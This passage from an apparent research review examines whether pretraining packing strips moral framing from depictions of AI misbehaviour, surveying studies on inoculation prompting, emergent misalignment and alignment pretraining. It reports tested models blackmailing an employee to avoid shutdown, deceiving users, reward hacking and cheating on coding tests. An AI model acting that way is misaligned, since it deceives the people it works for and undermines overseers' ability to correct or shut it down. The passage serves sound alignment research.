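Scale is one possible explanation. Llama 3 processed 15.6 trillion tokens at that length, about a hundred times as many as the models of Zhao and colleagues, who warn that larger models might behave differently. With more data and parameters, a model may learn to ignore unrelated documents without a mask. The 13-billion-parameter models loosely fit this pattern, since masking improved their reading comprehension by 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter models. But the reading tests were different, so the comparison is only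 suggestive. Longer sequences would also make masking more useful because they can hold more unrelated text.

Truncation may still matter even if masking matters little in large models. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, keeping documents whole improved context following about twice as much as masking did.

Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of packing methods over trillions of tokens. Recent models often use windows of 8,192 tokens or more, and the gain in context following was half as large at 8,192 as at 2,048. Larger models might also learn enough from intact documents to overcome the effect of fragments. But fragments of long documents remain common at these window sizes, and the Qwen pilot suggests that how long documents are handled can matter more than how short ones are packed.

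### Tests that come closest to values

A few of the benchmarks involve stories, truth or offensive language, although none measures how a model behaves. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, is the closest to reading fiction. Best-fit packing raised the score from 60.4 to 63.9 per cent at 2,048 tokens and from 61.0 to 64.8 per cent at 8,192. A model that follows a plot better may also be better at recognising when a narrator condemns a character, but Ding and colleagues did not score that separately.

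*KORMo* includes results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over popular misconceptions. Intra-document masking raised one of the benchmark's two scores from 32.8 to 35.7 per cent and left the other almost unchanged. A higher score means that the model is better at recognising true answers, but not necessarily that it would be less willing to deceive someone.

Two of the classification tests used by Zhao and colleagues measured how well models could identify hateful or offensive posts after seeing labelled examples. A model can become better at labelling such posts without becoming less likely to write them. None of the experiments tested the trained models in a situation where deceiving a user or operator would have helped them complete a task.

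## Does framing change what a model learns when the two are seen together?

The experiments on packing measured how well models use earlier text. Moral framing is worth protecting only if it also changes what a model learns from the passage it frames. If a model trained on a scene of scheming with its warning attached behaves just like one trained on the scene alone, separating the scene from the warning does not harm the model's dispositions.

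The best evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. Adding a sentence before bad behaviour in those examples can greatly change how widely the model repeats it. Results from pretraining are more mixed.

### Training with an instruction and testing without it

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on examples that showed an unwanted trait. They put a short system prompt (an instruction the model receives before the user's message) ahead of each example, asking for that trait. They then removed the instruction and measured how often the trait still appeared.

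In the first experiment, the training examples were correct answers to maths problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on them, GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, also used Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When the same examples each began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish once the instruction was removed, though it still often wrote in capitals.

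The researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. The table gives the share of its answers that showed only one of the two habits when they used a new system prompt with instructions to be helpful and concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

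Small changes in the test prompt mattered. Without the request to be concise, the 75 per cent in the middle row fell to 35.

Another experiment mixed Spanish and French answers in equal numbers. Trained on this mix with no instruction, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When an instruction to speak Spanish preceded only the Spanish half of the training examples, the model reliably answered in French, so its default behaviour came from the examples without an instruction. If stories worked the same way, fragments that had lost their framing would influence a model's default behaviour more than their share of the text suggests.

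The method also works on more serious behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions, for example by promoting anti-human views. Tan and colleagues placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples in three such training datasets, and the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared, although the models still wrote insecure code.

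### Why the instruction has this effect

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. If the instruction makes a Spanish answer likely, that answer adds little loss, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in other contexts. Their measurements during training fit this account. When the instruction was to answer in Spanish, the probability of capitalised English answers rose quickly, while that of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off.

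A concurrent paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches the idea mathematically. In a simplified version,

change in the trait without the instruction = k × (T_data − T_instruction),

where T_data is how often the training examples show the trait, T_instruction is how often the model already shows it when given the instruction, and k is the share of the change that carries over once the instruction is gone. Suppose that the examples always show the trait and that k is one half. An instruction that already produces the trait 80 per cent of the time leaves an increase of 10 percentage points. One that produces it only 10 per cent of the time leaves an increase of 45.

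The instruction therefore has to fit the behaviour. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string of characters did not work, and that a prompt closely resembling an effective one also failed when it did not mention the errors in the code. "You are evil" worked much less well than prompts containing "malicious". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to produce the intended behaviour, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.

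A model can also learn the necessary association beforehand. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob spoke Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. An association between a character called Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

On this account, a preface changes what the model learns only if it helps the model predict what follows. A warning about a treacherous machine would help, but a dedication would not. The preface need not approve of the behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers from another model that had been told to love owls, and the share of answers in which the trained model named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10 to 25 per cent. Adding an instruction to love or hate owls to the training data prevented the increase, but adding one to love birds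 did not. The researchers suspect that the word "owl" mattered more than the sentiment, so the result is weak evidence about moral judgement.

The explanation doesn't extend to endings, which come too late to make the scheming less surprising.

### Behaviour that returns

An instruction of this kind limits where a behaviour appears but does not remove it. Tan and colleagues brought back broad misbehaviour with prompts similar to the one used in training, and even with "You write secure code".

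In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that unrelated, harmless prompts can also trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The trained models gave misaligned answers, but the original model did not.

In another of their experiments, a small part of the training data matched Hitler's biography. When a question used a distinctive format from the training data, models trained without an inoculating instruction identified themselves as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did so, but the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers restored the instruction at test time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt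 any unexpected characters", also produced substantial rates. A different training instruction suppressed the behaviour in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back the most of the suppressed behaviour when the model represents them internally in a similar way to the training instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone.

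With fiction, a developer may want the model to link behaviour to a context, since a model that writes thrillers has to know how schemers act. The danger is that the model might represent its own situation, as an assistant working under human operators, much as it represents the story.

Two further results are more relevant to packing because they concern examples without the accompanying explanation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests the effect of developers' mistakes in choosing which examples need an instruction. When some examples of the unwanted trait lacked the instruction, average leakage of the trait across six setups rose at every error rate tested. Giving the instruction to clean examples had much less effect. Random cuts cause the more harmful mistake, since they remove the warning from some scheming scenes and leave it on others. Tan and colleagues cite a case study by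 Azarbal and colleagues (2025) in which removing explanatory context increased reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored.

### Insecure code for a class

A control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), allows an especially clean comparison. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the study used three sets of coding examples. In the first, the assistant supplied insecure code that nobody had asked for. In the second, it supplied secure code. The third contained the same insecure code as the first, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security.

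Models became broadly misaligned only when trained on unrequested insecure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a teacher requests the code, the request explains why it is insecure without implying malicious intent by the assistant. Since the code was identical in both cases, the difference must come from the text before it.

The protection was incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples in seven separate runs and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code rarely gave misaligned answers to either version of the questions. In GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, the misaligned share with the class framing was only 0.3 per cent. Tan and colleagues also brought back some misalignment with the prompt "I'm teaching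 a class on cybersecurity", and concluded that the classroom request works as a kind of inoculation.

### Labels on pretraining text

Developers have attached labels to pretraining text for years. CTRL, a language model from 2019, used control codes based on features such as a document's web address or the forum it came from. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) based the labels on scores for how well the text matched human preferences. A model can then train on both good and bad text, and a developer can use the label to request the good kind. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) reports that, in models of about 100 million parameters, this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did.

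Source labels are simpler because nobody has to judge the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text, then finishing training without the addresses so that the model also works without them. This made pretraining more efficient, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer the model's output. The method worked even with scrambled addresses, which suggests that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The address of a site called "Cautionary Tales" might therefore be a useful label even if the model ignored the meaning of the name.

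*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the results of 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, while topic labels and scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference to training speed. A quality score is closer to a verdict on the text than a web address is, but it does not indicate whether the conduct in the text is right or wrong. The experiment also did not measure the model's behaviour.

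*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) uses artificial languages with known hidden structure to show that training with labels can even make a model worse at inferring that structure from a short text. Similarly, a model that always saw a preface identifying the villain might become worse at working this out from the story. If the preface were sometimes missing, the model could get useful practice at this.

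A label at the start of a document is also easy to cut off. *Steerable by Design* (2026) instead attaches control signals to segments within a document, so they can change as the text does and stay close to the passages they describe.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues went further and used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages, producing more than 100 billion tokens of text that explained why the material was sensitive or dangerous. One page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They instructed the model to put a disclaimer before sensitive ideas, but also to make every sentence safe when read alone. The framing distance was therefore close to zero, so almost any cut would leave the explanation in place.

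They also added a special token to harmful text as a warning tag. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes inserting it with a 5 per cent chance at each token position. The tags are then about 20 tokens apart on average, and a 100-token fragment has only a 0.6 per cent chance of containing none. During generation, a search procedure can discard continuations that make the tag likely to come next.

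Maini and colleagues combined these methods with data filtering, examples of refusals and moral education texts to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The combined result doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

Sam and colleagues later varied when these measures began, using models of the same size and 600 billion training tokens. Each model trained only on safe text until the measures started, and one trained only on safe text throughout. Before any later training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary text generation, and those that began the measures after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest. Some exposure to harmful material in a suitable context may therefore be better than none. But the measures also included examples of refusals, which could explain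 much of the difference, and no schedule included harmful text without labels or rewriting.

### Framing inside documents about AI

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained on documents that describe AI systems misbehaving, which is closer to the scheming-machine story. They invented a new token to mark a "quarantine" mode. In the documents, AI systems give dangerous advice or deceive people in this mode but behave well outside it. A typical document explains the mode, shows a harmful answer and ends with a researcher's note on what was wrong with it.

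They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. After general assistant training, they trained it on 18,447 examples of risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. They then tested it outside that mode.

| Midtraining documents | Test prompt | Risky advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
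| None | Ordinary | 49% | 41% |
| Framed misbehaviour | Ordinary | 21% | 17% |
| Framed misbehaviour | Mentions "quarantine mode" in ordinary words | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved misbehaviour under the ordinary prompt, but an ordinary English phrase that resembled the special token brought most of it back. The method failed in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results at 550 billion. Increasing the amount of documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the results worse. A plain inoculating instruction was better at preventing risky advice and about as good on the other tests.

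The moral content of the documents explains only part of the benefit. Training some models on documents about harmless behaviour in quarantine mode, such as turning every conversation to baking, still reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points and other misalignment by 13, on average.

Before the risky-advice training, the model that had trained on framed misbehaviour gave no risky advice and was misaligned in only 2 per cent of the other tests. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same misbehaviour without framing, so these results do not show that the framing kept misbehaviour low. Studies that vary the amount of discourse about AI, such as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also address a different question.

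### Disclaimers and reliable sources

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that presented false factual claims as true. The models often used the claims in other tasks and defended them when challenged. Putting a disclaimer at the top of the documents barely reduced belief in the more plausible claims.

This may be consistent with inoculation prompting. An instruction to speak Spanish helps a model predict the answer, but a warning that a document is false does not help it predict which false claim comes next. A preface that calls the narrator a villain is somewhere between the two, because it helps the model predict villainy in general but not how the narrator will falsify the accounts. The model might learn those methods just as well without the preface.

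Models may not treat all sources alike, however. Slocum and colleagues cite research by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) suggesting that, when training documents conflict, models favour sources that appear trustworthy. A model might likewise learn to give less weight to a narrator described as a liar in the preface. It could learn this only if such prefaces appeared with unreliable narrators often enough in the training data, and cuts that separate the two would weaken the association.

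### From an instruction to a novel's preface

An inoculating instruction is usually a sentence or two long, names the behaviour directly and comes right before a short exchange. It, or a close paraphrase, also appears in thousands of similar examples. A novel's preface may be indirect, appear only once in the corpus and be thousands of tokens away from the scene it comments on. None of the inoculation experiments described here increased the distance between the instruction and the behaviour. Freeburg's chapter headings had no detectable effect at such distances, though a moral warning might.

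Most of the fine-tuning experiments also trained models on the assistant's own replies, whereas a novel describes other people. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested how much this difference matters. They trained models on everyday reactions that expressed a belief about oneself, such as being incapable, and measured how far the belief spread to other kinds of response. They presented the same sentences in four ways.

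| Presentation of the sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points | 19.2 points | 18.9 points |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 points | 15.6 points | 15.4 points |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 points | 12.8 points | 11.9 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |

The figures show how much more often the models chose the trained belief on kinds of question they had not trained on. Presenting the sentences as another person's thoughts reduced this spread by about a fifth to a quarter, and the worksheet reduced it by 39 to 49 per cent. Framing therefore affects what a model learns even when the text is about someone else, but much of the content still influences the model. The beliefs were not immoral and none of the presentations condemned them, so a preface that condemns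 the content could have a different effect.

The stage of training may matter too. Inoculation seems to rely on associations the model already has, so early in pretraining a model may not understand a preface well enough for it to change what the model expects. Later, it might learn more from the same preface.

The fine-tuning results apply most directly to a short warning just before the act, as in a brief news report or a forum post. Packing rarely separates the two. If the warning is 100 tokens from the act, random cuts every 8,192 tokens fall between them 1.2 per cent of the time. Cuts are much more likely to separate a warning from an act thousands of tokens away, but none of these experiments tested whether framing works at that distance.

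## Do depictions of misbehaviour in pretraining shape how a model behaves?

Whether stories about scheming AI systems keep their prefaces matters little if the stories don't affect how a model behaves. Researchers call the hypothesis that they do "self-fulfilling misalignment". Under this hypothesis, a model trained on text in which AI systems deceive or rebel would learn to predict such behaviour from AI systems, and then behave the same way when a developer tells it that it is one. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a 2025 essay that such text might be "poisoning" current models.

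Experiments have since shown that adding or removing text about AI changes how small models answer questions about what an AI would do. The evidence on how larger models act is mixed. OpenAI found little difference in behaviour between models trained on documents about well-behaved AI and those trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that training on documents about well-behaved AI greatly reduced blackmail in a test.

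### Training with more or less text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, a study led by Cameron Tice of Geodesic Research, compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The main comparison was between four versions.

- One model trained on ordinary data, including whatever the web contained about AI.
- For another, a list of keywords removed documents about AI, along with any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, including some harmless ones.
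- A third trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave. These made up about 1 per cent of its tokens.
- The last had the same amount of synthetic text, but the AI systems in it behave well.

The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

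They also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
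| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The rise in misaligned choices from 44.7 to 50.8 per cent doesn't show that the model came to prefer misbehaviour, because a model that guesses will choose the misaligned action half the time. The rates of 67 and 74 per cent are better evidence that bad examples do harm, but they come from models that received the documents late in training.

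Guessing also complicates the comparison between ordinary and filtered data. The model trained on ordinary data had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Because the researchers asked every question in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent. Some of the 14-point gap between the two models may therefore come from this tendency rather than from what they learned about AI.

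Post-training reduced that gap to about 4 points. In an odd reversal, the model that had trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining also became less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct, an effect they credit to Li and colleagues (2025). Real stories about scheming machines are also spread throughout pretraining, so this condition resembles them most. But the researchers trained each version only once and call the dynamics unintuitive.

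The benefit of good examples lasted longer, persisting through further training on 728 million tokens of harmless questions and coding tasks. But it did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four main models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

Ordinary training can also produce low scores on these questions. After its own post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time. It was almost certainly not trained on the synthetic documents, since larger Olmo 3 models helped write them. But Olmo 3 had more than ten times as much pretraining, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison.

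### Short articles and long stories

The study used the GPT-NeoX training library, with windows of 2,048 tokens in pretraining and 16,384 in midtraining. These details don't show how the documents were packed, but they allow an estimate. The synthetic documents average about 740 tokens. If the researchers joined documents end to end and cut at random, a cut would fall inside about 36 per cent of documents of that length during pretraining and 4.5 per cent during midtraining.

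Documents added late would then have reached the model whole more often, which could help explain their stronger effect. This can't be the full explanation, because the effect grew again between midtraining and the final billion tokens, even though both stages used the same window. Synthetic text also made up half of those last tokens, so the documents were far more concentrated.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. They added 5,219 rewritten public-domain works, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, and separately 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both sets did much worse than the short documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers point out that many of the tokens in stories describe scenery and plot, and that the test questions were closer to the short documents.

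Length may have contributed too. The rewritten works average about 169,000 tokens, so an average one would need at least eleven midtraining windows. Most windows would show the companion at work without the opening that introduced it or the ending in which it was rewarded. The study didn't test this by comparing whole stories with divided ones.

### OpenAI's test in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this step. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, to train all three to reason. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure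 the documents' effect.

| Test | Aligned compared with misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents gave better scores | The model without documents was in between |
| Conversations | Similar on all but two tests | Both kinds gave equal or better scores |
| Tasks carried out with tools | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

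The conversation tests included real ChatGPT exchanges that tend to elicit deception, and a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid replacement. The tool-based tests included coding problems with impossible requirements, which a model could pass only by cheating. The content of the documents made little consistent difference in these tests, which were much closer to ordinary use than a choice between two written options.

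The two exceptions among the conversation tests were a blackmail test, where the model trained on documents about aligned AI did better, and a benchmark of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, where the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better. On both tests, training on either kind of document gave substantially better results than training on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more salient, however the AI in them behaves. The experiment didn't test documents on an unrelated subject, so it can't rule out a more general effect of extra training.

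These negative results come from one set of documents at one point in training. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that documents added earlier might have more lasting effects. Models trained on text about AI safety might also detect that they are being tested and behave better for that reason.

### From characters in text to an assistant's conduct

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a way that stories about machines could influence how an AI assistant behaves. During pretraining, a model has to predict what many kinds of people and machines will say, so it learns to simulate them as characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Because the Assistant is an AI, the model may draw on the AI characters it learned in pretraining, including those from fiction.

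A strict version of this account treats post-training as evidence about which character the Assistant is:

P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × P(D | c),

where c is a character, D is the set of post-training examples, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Pretraining supplies P(c), the probability of each character before the examples. Each example then favours the characters that would have been likely to produce it.

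Suppose the only two candidates are a trustworthy machine, with a probability of 80 per cent, and a machine that behaves well until someone tries to switch it off, with a probability of 20 per cent. Both would give the same replies in ordinary conversations, so post-training on any number of these would leave the probabilities unchanged. If the trustworthy machine would always accept shutdown and the other only one time in ten, a single example of accepting shutdown would raise the probability of the trustworthy one to about 98 per cent. Pretraining would therefore matter most in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

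In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded such a goal, so the model probably drew on its pretraining. But this is weak evidence that it would pursue such a goal unprompted, because the model was completing a story that the researchers had started.

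Research on GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This suggests that fine-tuning can bring out a character the model already represents.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains, and consider the strict version too strong. In one test, a user's message described a coin flip that would decide whether the user asked for help with a pleasant maths problem or with poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the user's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the coin landed on the maths problem 88 per cent of the time and on the poisoning 1 per cent. The pretrained model showed no such preference, so post-training had changed the model's predictions even where the Assistant wasn't speaking.

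In *Alignment Pretraining*, more text about malign AI made models more malign after post-training only if they received the text late. The paper has been cited as evidence for the broader claim that more such text produces a more malign assistant.

### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

Anthropic has applied this reasoning to its own model Claude Opus 4. In a fictional scenario, the model learned that a company planned to shut it down and that the employee responsible was having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* reports that the model blackmailed the employee up to 96 per cent of the time, whereas no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. Anthropic considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that it came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to discourage it. Nearly all the safety training at the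 time consisted of conversations, but the scenario required the model to act on its own with tools.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the fuller technical account, says the model's expectations about AI "most likely" came from science fiction. It suggests that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued that story.

In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. We would expect this if safety training had tied good conduct to a particular character without changing the model's general picture of AI. But misbehaviour was still common when the AI was named Claude.

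The researchers then tried to change that general picture by training a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was about blackmail, but misbehaviour fell significantly in scenarios that tempted the model to do wrong. With a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

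This is good evidence that stories can improve conduct, but weaker evidence that other stories caused the problem. Another of the team's datasets contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on just 3 million tokens of it reduced misbehaviour from 22 to about 1 per cent. Since advice to humans also worked, we can infer little about the cause of the misbehaviour from the success of good stories. A direct test would compare models pretrained with and without fiction about evil AI.

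The comparison model also received none of the document training. In OpenAI's experiment, documents about misaligned AI improved scores on blackmail too, so part of Anthropic's gain might come from training on any text about AI ethics. The two companies' experiments differed in many other ways. Anthropic's stories described a character's reasons and state of mind in detail, while OpenAI's documents presented isolated dilemmas. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, and OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

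### Would the effect last in a capable model?

A multiple-choice score may not predict how a model behaves, but Tice and colleagues report some reassuring evidence. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models with emergent misalignment also scored worse on the questions. The test evidently measures something related to misbehaviour, but OpenAI's results show that training can change the score without changing behaviour much.

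Later training may also outweigh anything a model learned from stories. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning in post-training, although developers now use it extensively. OpenAI found that in conversations and tool-based tasks, additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training could produce goal-directed behaviour that depends little on any character. Game-playing networks have learned to pursue goals without training on human examples.

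A model may also misbehave without fictional examples to imitate. Avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources help with many goals, so a capable system could discover their usefulness by reasoning, even if every story about a rebellious machine were removed from its training data. The two explanations are compatible, since stories could make a system more likely to consider such actions.

If developers add mass-produced documents about virtuous AI as a remedy, a capable model might recognise them as artificial and learn little from them, or conclude that its developers had tried to manipulate it. Existing evidence gives this concern limited support. Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers did little to stop models from absorbing plausible false claims, and Anthropic's stories worked although they were clearly fictional. Future models might be more discerning, but the objection would still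 apply only to text that developers add, because the novels and essays already on the web are genuine.

### The same depiction with and without its framing

All of these experiments change which depictions a model trains on, and the moral framing changes with them. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about dangerous AI, they removed cautionary tales along with their warnings, as well as technical essays that explained why deception would be wrong. The lower rate of misaligned answers could be due to the loss of the depictions, the loss of the commentary, or both.

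The synthetic documents about misaligned AI could also contain some framing. OpenAI reproduces one example, a news feature about an AI monitor that notices a security flaw and stays silent. The article then discusses what that decision implies for the design of safer systems. If the document were cut before that discussion, the remaining text would show an AI concealing a flaw, with no indication that anyone objected.

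Anthropic came closest to separating an act from the reasons given for it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the refusals also explained the ethical considerations, it fell to 3 per cent. The reasons evidently affected what the model learned from similar conduct. However, the examples showed good conduct, the assistant gave the reasons in its own reply, and the conduct and reasons were always in the same training example. None of these studies trained one model on scenes of scheming with their warnings and outcomes attached, and another on the same scenes without them.

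## Could packing choices affect a model's dispositions, and how could that be tested?

Packing could change a model's dispositions by removing moral framing only if five conditions all hold.

1. Packing often separates depictions of wrongdoing from their framing.
2. The model cannot infer the missing framing from the rest of the fragment.
3. The model would have learned something different if the framing had been visible.
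4. What the model learns about characters in text carries over to the assistant that developers make from it.
5. Later training does not erase the difference.

No published experiment appears to test all of these together, and the evidence for each is uneven.

### How well supported is each condition?

The claim that truncation and packing separate depictions of wrongdoing from their moral framing has the firmest support, because it follows from the lengths of documents and context windows. However, nobody has counted how many depictions are far enough from their framing to be at risk.

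A model can infer some of the missing framing, because the style of even a short passage can show what kind of text it comes from. *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* (2010) describes a program that used the network of words in a text to tell novels from news stories. It came close to its best accuracy with samples of 200 words, about 3 per cent of an 8,192-token window. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a text's genre from the internal activations of Mistral-7B. Their best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 98 per cent on one dataset and 71 per cent on another. Finer distinctions, such as those between literary genres, are harder to make. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, without extra training, correctly named the genre of 57 per cent of literary excerpts.

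But recognising a text as a thriller doesn't tell a model whether the narrator gets caught or whether the author admires him. Recognising fiction may also offer little protection if, as Marks and colleagues propose, the assistant draws partly on fictional AI characters.

Most of the evidence that visible framing changes what a model learns comes from fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, an instruction placed directly before bad conduct limited how widely the model repeated it. Nobody has shown the same effect when thousands of tokens of narrative separate the framing from the conduct, or when the framing comes afterward, in the ending.

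There is better evidence that conduct in stories can carry over to an assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on 6,000 stories about human characters, and the assistant adopted misaligned behaviour that appeared in response to a trigger. Stories had more influence when their characters resembled the assistant. The results also suggest that models represent the assistant as similar to people from elite universities.

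Framing might therefore matter by changing how much a character resembles the assistant. A preface that exposes a courteous, capable narrator as a fraud could weaken that resemblance. Without the preface, the text depicts only a courteous, capable person who sometimes lies. The experiment did not vary moral framing, so this is still a hypothesis.

The most doubtful condition is that the effect would persist through later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a model of about 110 billion parameters trained on 190 million tokens about trade dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this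 to 13 per cent.

The documents had more lasting influence where fine-tuning gave no guidance. Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in fine-tuning, and the documents raised adherence to them from 19 to 53 per cent. In another model, they raised rule-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. If stories influence a finished assistant, they probably do so mostly in situations that post-training does not cover.

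Post-training can also hide a difference between models without removing it. Maini and colleagues found that safety tuning made models refuse harmful requests at similar rates, whether or not they had received safety measures in pretraining. After further training on maths problems, the success rate of harmful requests nearly quadrupled in the model pretrained without those measures but rose only slightly in the others.

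### Reasons to expect an effect

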